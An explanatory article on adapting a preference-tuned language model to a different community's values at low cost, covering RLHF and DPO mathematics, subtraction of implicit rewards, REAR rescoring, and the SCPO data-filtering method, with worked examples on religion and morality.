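# Adapting an aligned language model to another community's preferences at low cost, and what is lost

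## What does it mean to re-aim an aligned model at another community?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Its developers then tune it on human judgments about which of its answers are better. This second stage, preference tuning, is a large part of alignment, which means bringing a model's behaviour into line with what people want. The judgments come from relatively few people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, contrasts a few thousand raters with billions of users, and describes the existing datasets as predominantly English-speaking, Western and educated. An organisation that serves another population can collect new judgments and tune the model again, which is expensive, or correct the finished model by cheaper means.

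Re-aiming an aligned model means changing it to follow the preferences of a target community instead of those of its source community. The source community is the people whose judgments originally shaped the model, and the target community is the people the adapted model has to serve.

Suppose a developer has tuned an assistant on the preferences of mostly American and British raters, and a network of schools in Kenya now uses it. A pupil asks whether someone can be a good person without believing in God. The assistant could say yes, because morality comes from empathy and upbringing, or it could say that a moral life rests on faith. In a spring 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 94% of Kenyan adults think belief in God is necessary to be moral, while 68% of Americans think it is not. In an earlier Pew survey, 76% of British respondents also said it was not necessary, as the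 *Church Times* reported in *‘Belief not needed’ to live a moral life, say majority* (2023). Kenyan raters would probably prefer the religious reply and American and British raters the secular one, so an assistant that had learned from the American and British choices would give Kenyan pupils the secular reply.

### How preference tuning works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting people's choices between responses and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model. A reward model is a second model that scores responses so that the scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

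Much of the effect of tuning is on how a model responds. Lambert gives the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the untuned Llama 3.1 405B and the tuned Tülu 3 405B. Both supply George W. Bush's name, but Llama then runs on into scraps of unrelated web text, while Tülu adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses to it, and $r$ for a hidden score that each response has in the raters' eyes. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

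$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The chance that a rater picks the first response is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of both exponentiated scores. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first response scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher.

Nobody observes the scores, so the reward model has to infer them from recorded choices. With $y_w$ for the response the rater chose, $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns a score gap into the Bradley-Terry probability, training minimises

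$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with the largest corrections where a rejected response scores far above the chosen one.

The score therefore measures what the raters liked, and it may fit other people badly. Deepak and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. A South African participant asked chatbots "Do rich people control the government?" and gave 93 points out of 100 to a reply that the topic is complex and involves many factors, and 80 to a reply that certain wealthy individuals and organisations have significant influence. A general-purpose reward model scored the two replies −0.34 and 1.06, respectively. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 1.40 gives the participant's actual choice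 a probability of about 20%. This is only one participant, though, and the same reward model may be wrong about many Americans too.

Disagreement among the raters disappears in a similar way. In Gârbacea's example, if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a single score favours directness for everybody.

The last step uses the score to change the language model. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability with which the model in training produces response $y$, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model, the one that preference training starts from. The objective is

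$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training looks for the model whose own responses have the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures drift as the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

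This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The ideal tuned model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. If the Kenyan pupil's question had only two possible replies, the reference model gave each of them 50%, and the secular reply's reward was one point higher, the tuned model would give the secular reply 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$.

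A model tuned in this way is the product of the reference model and a factor that comes from the source community's raters, which suggests re-aiming it by dividing out that factor and multiplying in another community's. However, a reply that the reference model almost never produces will usually stay rare after the multiplication. Had the reference model produced the religious reply once in a thousand times, a reward favouring that reply by one point at $\beta = 0.5$ would have raised its frequency only to about seven in a thousand.

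Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

A response's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable tuning has made it, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. Since Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on gaps, the shared term cancels when two responses to one prompt meet. What remains can go straight into the reward model's loss. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the language model in training, and $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the factor by which training has so far changed the probability of response $y$ to the prompt. The loss is then

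$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against a reference model. It makes the largest updates on pairs that the language model currently ranks in the wrong order. Developers don't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop.

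The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, the reward that the tuned model acts as if it maximised. In the two-reply example at $\beta = 0.5$, tuning raised the secular reply from 50% to 88% and lowered the religious one from 50% to 12%. The two log-ratios differ by about 2, and multiplying by $\beta$ recovers the one-point difference in reward used in tuning. Anyone with both the tuned model and its reference model can therefore estimate what the source community rewarded without seeing the raters' data. Because the $Z(x)$ term is unknown, implicit rewards can rank two replies to the same prompt but cannot compare replies to different prompts. The equation also holds exactly only for a model that has reached the optimum, which real training runs approach at best.

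### What counts as a community's preference

Most of the research defines communities by country because surveys and rating datasets record country, although this is a crude way to describe how people differ. Oh and colleagues, for instance, treat the views of the United States and the United Kingdom as the majority view and those of seven other countries as minority views.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 15,000 people, from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose among replies to everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers generated the replies with language models and curated them by hand so that some expressed religious and traditional values and others secular ones. A second set of replies contrasted individual autonomy with economic and physical security.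 People within each country differed widely, but the countries differed little from one another on these dimensions.

That result is in tension with the survey figures on God and morality but does not contradict them. Kenya was not among the five countries, and requests for travel tips or help with writing seldom touch on faith. National differences may be large on direct moral questions and small on ordinary requests. Some ordinary requests can still bring out these differences. Zhang and colleagues use the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", to which one user base might want comfort that affirms their faith and another a secular reply about healing taking time. In any case, an opinion in a survey is only indirect evidence of which chatbot reply a person would pick.

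The same study tested 21 language models on the same prompts. In English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of the human preferences. Many Americans preferred other answers, so a model re-aimed at a more religious country could suit part of its source community better.

Preferences also change over time. In India, 65% of adults called divorce morally wrong in 2025, up from 53% a decade earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026). "The target community's preferences" is therefore shorthand for a summary, usually an average, of what a particular sample chose in a particular year.

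People often use "localising a model" to mean something other than adapting it to another community's preferences. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists local languages and accents, local laws, and cultural norms and values as separate items, a distinction worth keeping.

Following a government's rules is different from matching its people's preferences. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might carry content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A developer can check whether an output complies with such a line, or with a statute, by comparing it with the rule. That check doesn't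 show which of two answers Emirati residents would choose, and some may well want the one the rule forbids.

Changing a model's language is also different from re-aiming it, since a Swahili translation of the secular reply is still secular. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models' secular, self-expressive lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and security-minded answers. A developer who tunes a model in English and deploys it in Hindi may therefore be changing the values it expresses as well as its language.

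Factual knowledge is the easiest of these to mistake for values. A model might be able to report that nearly all Kenyans tie morality to God and still answer the pupil's question as an American rater would like. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that models fall short because of their default behaviour, not because they lack knowledge. When they drew four independent answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. When they instead asked for four responses that "represent diverse values", without naming any value, the figure rose to 60%. OpenAI's rule is that localisation may alter language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". This rule is simple to apply to the date of an election but much harder to apply to the pupil's question, where the dispute is about morality itself.

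### Where evidence about communities comes from

Most of the evidence on what communities prefer comes from three collections. The World Values Survey repeatedly asks people in many countries about their values, but it has no questions about chatbots. Zhang and colleagues call it the most comprehensive survey of its kind. The five-country study used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from the survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression.

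*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which tests models with survey questions on world affairs. Each item contains a question, its answer options and the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. For example, 79% of Chileans and 54% of Mexicans approved of the United States re-establishing diplomatic relations with Cuba. A researcher can compare those shares with the probabilities or scores that a model gives to the same options.

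PRISM comes closest to the judgments that preference tuning uses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models in late 2023 and rated the replies on a sliding scale. The researchers steered many of the conversations towards values and controversy, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The ranking of models depended on who was rating. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and llama-7b seven places lower among Asian participants, although Kirk and colleagues warn that samples of a hundred people are noisy. No model satisfied a majority even within the United States, where participants picked the most popular one 45% of the time when it appeared among four.

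PRISM has two weaknesses as a guide to target communities. Every participant spoke English, so its Chilean and Mexican raters are not typical of their countries, and only the American and British samples are census-matched. The samples from other countries are also small. When Oh and colleagues kept only countries with more than 20 respondents, seven remained besides the two majority countries.

Oh and colleagues also found that a general-purpose reward model already agreed with a large share of those countries' choices, including on questions like how to mow a lawn. A test made up of such questions cannot distinguish a re-aimed model from an unchanged one.

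### Four places to make the change

Collecting new preference data and tuning a model on it is expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid 3,603 annotators between $28 and $90 an hour to produce about 233,000 comparisons for their dataset, and tuning is an additional cost. According to Albergotti, even OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets because the cost would be prohibitive, and instead adjusts them with further post-training.

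A correction that uses fewer resources can change the reward, the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text), or the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

| Where the change goes | Data from the target community | Access to the model | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
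| Reward | Choices between responses, to train or correct a reward model | Ability to tune the model; for an implicit reward, the reference model as well | None after tuning; several drafts per answer if the reward only picks the best draft |
| Weights | Enough to fine-tune one model, unless a suitable one is already public | Open weights, and usually a public base checkpoint | None |
| Activations | Pairs of texts that contrast the two outlooks | Open weights and control of the running model | Very little |
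| Output probabilities | Enough to tune a small guiding model, or a written description of the community | Next-token probabilities, and models that share a vocabulary | At least one more model run per token |

The requirements in the access column can rule out a method even when a model's weights are open. Arithmetic on weights usually starts from a task vector, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Computing it requires the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, but some developers release only the finished model. Computing the implicit reward also requires a reference model. A steering vector, a direction added to the activations, needs no earlier checkpoint, but whoever applies it must run the model on their own machines. With a closed commercial model, outsiders can sometimes pay the provider to tune it, or they can generate several drafts and use their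 own reward model to select one.

They can also write instructions in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. Gârbacea considers this attractive where storing separate parameters for each user is infeasible, but adds that prompts can guide surface behaviour but do not easily reshape the underlying reasoning.

Even a large set of preferences from the target community can fail to convey its values if the replies people choose between don't differ on those values. Developers usually collect preferences by sampling a few replies from existing models and asking people to choose. If every reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, a religious rater's choice among them carries no information about faith. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM's prompts, using a language model in place of human raters to choose whichever reply better fitted a given value. Fine-tuning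 on the original replies, which came from 21 different models, produced models that beat their untuned versions on that value barely more often than chance. When one model instead wrote four deliberately different replies to each prompt, the win rate rose to between roughly 70% and 90%.

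## Can the source community's reward be subtracted and the target's added?

On paper it can. Let $r_S$ be the source community's reward and $r_T$ the target community's. Let $\pi_S$ be the source model, and $\pi_T$ the model that would have come out if the target community's raters had supplied the original judgments. If both models start from the same reference model, face the same penalty $\beta$ and reach the optimum, each follows the formula for the ideal tuned model:

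$$\pi_S = \frac{1}{Z_S}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_S/\beta}, \qquad \pi_T = \frac{1}{Z_T}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_T/\beta}$$

Dividing $\pi_T$ by $\pi_S$ cancels the reference model, which leaves

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) = \frac{Z_S(x)}{Z_T(x)}\;\pi_S(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_T(x,y)-r_S(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal target model is the source model reweighted by the target community's reward minus the source community's. This follows from the KL-penalised objective and is not an experimental finding.

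*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) states the same identity for a model tuned on one reward and a developer who wants another, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) repeats it. Neither paper is about communities. *Transfer Q* uses the identity to reweight text as the model writes it. One set of tests used artificial target rewards, made by altering the source reward model. In those tests, the version of the method that corrected for the difference between the two rewards scored higher on the target reward than a version that ignored it. The tests don't show whether people like the resulting text.

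Let A be the secular reply to the Kenyan pupil's question and B the religious reply. Suppose the reference model gives each of them 50%, and $\beta = 1$. The source raters' rewards are 2 for A and 0 for B, so the source model picks A 88% of the time. The target raters' rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, so a model tuned on their judgments from the start would pick A 27% of the time. The correction multiplies the source model's probability of A by $e^{-2}$ and of B by $e^{1}$. After normalisation, the corrected model picks A with exactly the same probability as the model tuned on the target raters' judgments.

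### Why a KL penalty keeps the source's reward

A developer who has a reward model for the target community will usually just continue training. They take the finished source model, optimise $r_T$, and penalise drift away from that model. The source model has now taken the reference model's place in the formula, so the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{naive}} \;\propto\; \pi_S\, e^{r_T/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(r_S+r_T)/\beta}$$

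The two rewards add up, and the source community's reward keeps its full weight. In the pupil's case, A now has a total reward of 2 and B has 1, so the model still gives A, the secular reply, 73% of the time, even though the developer has trained on the target community's preferences until nothing more could be gained.

*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a robotics paper with an appendix on language models, derives this sum and points out that the KL penalty does more than stop a model from drifting. Other researchers rely on the sum. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proves that tuning a model for helpfulness and then for safety, or in the reverse order, gives the same optimum as tuning for both at once. *Q-Adapter* (Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to maximise a model's unknown original reward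 plus a new one, so that the model forgets less. Developers want to keep the original reward when it covers safety and general skill, but keeping it works against the target community when the two rewards contradict each other.

Increasing the weight on $r_T$ does not fix this. Tripling it would lower the probability of A to 27% for the pupil's question. But on a prompt where both communities prefer A, with source rewards of (2, 0) and target rewards of (1, 0), the model with the tripled reward picks A 99% of the time, whereas the ideal target model picks it 73% of the time. On a prompt where the target raters have no preference, the model keeps the source model's 88% probability of picking A, whatever the weight.

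Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, propose exaggerating the reward by a different amount for each prompt. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the neutral reply one point more. Optimising that one-point gap at $\beta = 1$ raises the neutral reply's share only to 23%, while exaggerating the gap to three points raises it to 69%. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the user does best when every reply whose value to the user is above a threshold gets the maximum and every reply below it gets 0. The threshold for each prompt is the average value that the resulting model delivers, which the developer can estimate from sampled replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons against each baseline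 on average.

The method is attractive for re-aiming because it does not require knowing $r_S$. However, it maximises average satisfaction rather than reproducing the target community's mix of views. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards of (0, 1) mean that 27% of the target raters' choices went to the secular reply. The ideal target model in the example gives that reply 27% of the time, while an all-or-nothing reward pushes that share as low as the maximum allows.

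Real training does not always follow the formula. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained simulated robots to run, then fine-tuned them on an extra reward, such as jumping higher, with a KL penalty towards the original behaviour. The two-legged "half cheetah" kept 98% of its original reward, the one-legged hopper 65%, and the four-legged ant 8%. An ant trained from scratch on both rewards reached 77% of that original reward, so the KL-penalised ant fell far short of the optimum. The researchers attribute this to the starting behaviour, which was not itself optimal. These are small controllers, not language models, but the results are a reason to measure how much of the original reward survives instead of inferring it from the equation.

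Wang, Zhu and colleagues also give the old model its own weight $\omega$, separate from the rest of the penalty, that developers can adjust. The optimum is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\omega}\, e^{(\omega r_S + r_T)/\beta}$. Lowering $\omega$ shrinks the source reward, but it shrinks the reference model's contribution equally, and with it the ability to write fluent text. At $\omega = 0$, the half cheetah's original reward fell from 5,897 to −1,150. Removing $r_S$ alone requires a separate estimate of it.

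### Zero points and scale

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that preference data determine only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's zero point is arbitrary. This doesn't affect subtraction, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which normalisation removes. But a developer who wants to find the questions on which two communities differ most has to compare these differences, not raw scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items that training comparisons connect. If raters never compared one kind of reply with any other, the data don't determine how its score relates to the rest.

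The scale of the reward matters much more. Suppose the developer estimates $r_S$ as (1, 0) when it is actually (2, 0). The correction removes only half of the source's preference, and the corrected model picks A 50% of the time. An estimate of (3, 0) removes too much, and the model picks A 12% of the time.

| Model | Effective reward for A and B | How often it picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (0, 0) | 50% |
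| Source model | (2, 0) | 88% |
| Ideal target model | (0, 1) | 27% |
| Source model tuned on $r_T$ with a KL penalty | (2, 1) | 73% |
| Corrected, $r_S$ estimated at half its scale | (1, 1) | 50% |
| Corrected, $r_S$ estimated at one and a half times its scale | (−1, 1) | 12% |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that the Bradley-Terry formula follows from a more general model only if the random noise in people's choices has a fixed size of one unit. This assumption sets the scale of the rewards. A reward gap therefore measures how strong the raters' preference is relative to their inconsistency, and careless raters look like raters with weak preferences. Suppose the target raters favour B over A by two points but answer at random half of the time. They will choose B in 69% of comparisons, and the fitted gap will be 0.8. A model corrected with that gap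 will pick A 31% of the time, but the raters would pick it only 12% of the time if they always answered carefully.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a proof that comparisons alone, however many, cannot separate what raters value from how much attention they paid and what they choose by default. A larger reward model doesn't help either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds that when noise varies between responses, pairwise choices cannot reveal the level or the scale of the reward. It adds information about each response relative to two fixed anchors, which recovered both the rewards and the noise in a simulation.

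This is a particular problem for re-aiming because the source and target raters usually work under different conditions. For example, one dataset may come from paid annotators and the other from volunteers on a website. The difference between the two reward models then reflects how carefully each group rated as well as what each group values.

Using the implicit reward removes the uncertainty about the scale of $r_S$, but not of $r_T$. The log-ratio $\log(\pi_S/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures $r_S/\beta$ in the units in which tuning actually moved the model, so the developer doesn't have to guess how noisy the source raters' judgments were. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, note that any aligned model has such a "secret" reward.

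### Subtracting everything the source raters taught

Using the whole implicit reward has a drawback of its own. Put it into the identity in place of $r_S$, and the source model cancels out:

$$\pi_S\; e^{r_T/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_S} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{r_T/\beta}$$

Fully subtracting the source reward and adding $r_T$ leaves, after normalisation, the reference model tuned on $r_T$. A developer who has the reference model could get the same result by tuning it on $r_T$ directly. Full subtraction also removes preferences that the two communities share. The source raters rewarded clear, polite and safe answers as well as secular ones, and the model loses all of these preferences unless $r_T$ includes them.

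A third reply, C, which insults the pupil for asking, shows what is lost. The reference model gives each reply a probability of one third, and the source raters' rewards for A, B and C are 2, 0 and −3. The target raters compared only A with B, and the example assumes that their reward model gives C a reward of 0.

| Model | A, secular | B, religious | C, insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |
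| After subtracting all of $r_S$ and adding $r_T$ | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| After changing the rewards of A and B only | 27% | 72% | 1.3% |

The method in the last row splits the source reward into a shared part and a part specific to the source community, and replaces only the specific part. The shared part appears in both rewards, so it cancels in $r_T - r_S$, and the source model keeps what it has learned about insults. The developer has to estimate the difference between the communities where they disagree and set it to zero elsewhere. Preference data don't label which part is shared, so the developer has to judge where the disagreements are. No version of the subtraction changes the leanings that the reference model has from its own training text.

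### Rescoring answers with a stated preference

REAR, short for realignment reward, makes a split of this kind without any preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, assume that a model's reward is the sum of a part for answering the question and a part for respecting a preference that the user has written into the prompt. They estimate the preference part by computing a response's probability twice, with and without the preference text $p$. Leaving aside a discount factor for later tokens, a response's score is

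$$S(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x,p) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is with the preference in the prompt. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is the model's ordinary log-probability given the preference, and higher values exaggerate the preference's effect. The researchers settled on $\lambda = 20$. They generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score to choose between branches while generating an answer.

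Suppose a line about the religious outlook of the pupil's school lowers the probability of the secular reply from 88% to only 80%. At $\lambda = 3$, the secular reply still scores higher by 0.16. At $\lambda = 20$, the religious reply scores higher by more than 10 points. REAR then outweighs the source reward, much as a multiplied $r_T$ would, but does not remove it, because the first term of the score still contains it at full weight.

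The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 16 drafts per prompt. PrefEval measures whether a model follows preferences that a user has stated (one user wants enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes games). On this benchmark, the model's ordinary answers scored 67.0. Picking the best draft by REAR scored 74.1, the branching search scored 77.7, and having the model judge the 16 drafts scored 69.0. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the branching search raised the score from 74.6 to 86.4 with the same $\lambda$. On another benchmark, which has detailed criteria for every prompt, the score rose only from 75.3 to 76.8. The gains also shrank when a long conversation separated the preference from the question. After 100 intervening turns, the score was 7.2, against 4.0 for ordinary answers.

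With the same 16-draft selection, REAR, which needs no training, beat a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks. Varying $\lambda$ between 3 and 50 made little difference.

The evidence about communities is only indirect, though, because the benchmarks contain individual preferences and assigned roles. Language models also graded the main preference tests. A preference such as "I dislike games" is easier to state than the moral outlook of Kenyan parents. A developer would have to put that outlook into words, and REAR would then amplify whatever the model associates with those words, including stereotypes.

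Selection also requires that at least one draft be suitable. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that a KL penalty already confines tuning to replies that the starting model supports. Choosing among 16 drafts is more restrictive. If the model produces a religious reply once in a thousand times even with the preference in the prompt, fewer than 2% of 16-draft sets will contain such a reply.

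### Exporting the source's reward to other languages

A developer can also use the implicit reward to transfer the source's preferences instead of removing them. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) describes taking this reward from a weak aligned model and using it to tune a stronger one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, transfer it from English to other languages, where preference data are scarce.

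They started with a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO on English data. They translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and had the model write ten replies to each. To score a Spanish reply, they paired it with the original English prompt plus an instruction to answer in Spanish, and computed the implicit reward from the tuned model and its reference model. They paired the best and worst replies to each prompt and trained the model on these preference pairs. They repeated the process once.

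GPT-4o compared 100 pairs per language and agreed with 66% of the labels on average, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring replies against the prompt in their own language gave 59% agreement, and translating the replies into English first gave 52%. A reward model trained on votes from real multilingual users reached 63%.

After two rounds, the model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. Part of that gain came from longer answers, which judge models tend to favour. Corrected for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall. In separate runs with lower-resource languages, the uncorrected win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

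Two of their checks matter to anyone who plans to subtract an implicit reward. Leaving out a length penalty made the trained model's answers about 22% longer, so the reward had also learned to favor long answers. The reward depends, too, on which checkpoint it is measured against. Measuring the second round's reward against the first-round model instead of the original reference model lowered the length-corrected win rate from 18.2% to 16.7%.

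The results provide very little evidence about communities. The English preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 AI judgments, and GPT-4 models did the evaluation. The study used no preferences from Spanish or Swahili speakers, and Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment to future work. For the pupil's question in Swahili, a source reward of (2, 0) would mark the secular reply as the winner, and training would make that reply more common.

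The method suits prompts on which the communities agree, such as a request for a clear explanation of fractions. A developer could use the source community's reward to label those prompts and spend the budget for human raters on prompts where the communities disagree.

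## How much preference data from the target community is needed?

Researchers have reported gains from as few as a hundred comparisons, while others have trained on thousands without teaching a model anything about the values they cared about. The total number of comparisons matters less than how many of them are ones where the target and source communities prefer different responses.

### Training on the pairs that a general model gets wrong

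Oh and colleagues designed Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) to make better use of small national datasets. They used PRISM ratings from participants in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. For each country, they trained a reward model on 85% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They started from two public reward models, one from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant and a larger one, with 8 billion parameters, from the Tülu 3 project. Each unchanged starting model also served as the "general model", which represented mainstream preferences.

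SCPO first filters the training pairs. Let $r_g$ be the general model's score, and $p_g$ the Bradley-Terry probability it implies for the rater's actual choice. A pair stays in the training set only if

$$p_g(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) < \tau$$

Setting $\tau = 0.5$ keeps only the pairs that the general model ranks in the opposite order from the participant. For example, it removes an Israeli participant's preference for a proper answer about mowing a lawn, because the general model already prefers that answer.

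The second step gives each remaining pair a weight, by which its term in the reward model's loss is multiplied:

$$W = \min\Big(1,\; e^{\,(r_g(x,y_w)-r_g(x,y_l))/T}\Big)$$

The setting $T$ controls how steeply the weight falls. At $T = 1$, a pair on which the general model is nearly indifferent counts almost fully. A South African's choice between two poems about family has a weight of about 0.75, because the general model scored the rejected poem only 0.28 points higher. The South African participant's choice about rich people and the government, where the gap was 1.40, has a weight of 0.25.

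Oh and colleagues report each model's accuracy on all of a country's test pairs and its accuracy on the pairs that the general model ranks wrongly, which they call "true country-specific" preferences. The unchanged OpenAssistant model scores zero on the second set by definition. The last column below is derived from these two scores and the general model's accuracy in each country, and is not in their results.

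| OpenAssistant reward model, average of seven countries | All pairs | Pairs the general model gets wrong | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on all of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 36% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | about 92% |
| Filter and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | about 78% |
| Filter and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

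Ordinary fine-tuning achieves respectable accuracy across all pairs, but where the general model was wrong, the fine-tuned model still gives the same wrong answer almost three times out of four. Most of its accuracy comes from preferences it had before fine-tuning on the country's data.

Filtering alone has the opposite problem. The general model got every training pair wrong, so the easiest thing to learn is to reverse its judgments. A model that reversed all of them would score 100% on the country-specific pairs and 0% on the others. The filtered model partly learned to do this, and would be a poor guide to what South Africans or Chileans like.

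The tuned version has the best overall score, but it beats ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.3 points on each test set. Tuning raised $\tau$ to 0.7, which readmits pairs on which the general model mildly agrees with the rater and gives them the full weight of 1. This pulled the model back towards the general model's judgments. The untuned version is more attractive for adapting to a community's preferences, because it scores only 0.7 points lower overall and gets 40.6% of the country-specific pairs right.

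The results support choosing data by disagreement, up to a point. The tuned filter keeps 58% of the pairs. In a separate comparison, training on those pairs with weighting gave 63.7% accuracy, against 60.3% for a random selection of the same size and 61.1% for all the pairs. But when training used only the 11% of pairs that the general model got most badly wrong, overall accuracy fell to 45.6%.

On the stronger Tülu 3 model, however, the method did not help. The unchanged model scored 62.6% on all pairs, compared with 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, 63.0% for weighting alone, and 61.8% for the tuned full method. Oh and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfits when it trains on so few pairs. The tests are also small. Mexico's percentages, for example, are consistent with a test set of only about 120 pairs.

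They also compared the OpenAssistant models' scores for survey answers with the answers people gave in GlobalOpinionQA. Average similarity rose from 83.0% for the unchanged model to 89.7% with SCPO. This test covered only four countries, and they left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better than SCPO there on PRISM. They also did not run ordinary fine-tuning on the survey questions, so the gain may come from the national data rather than from how SCPO selects it.

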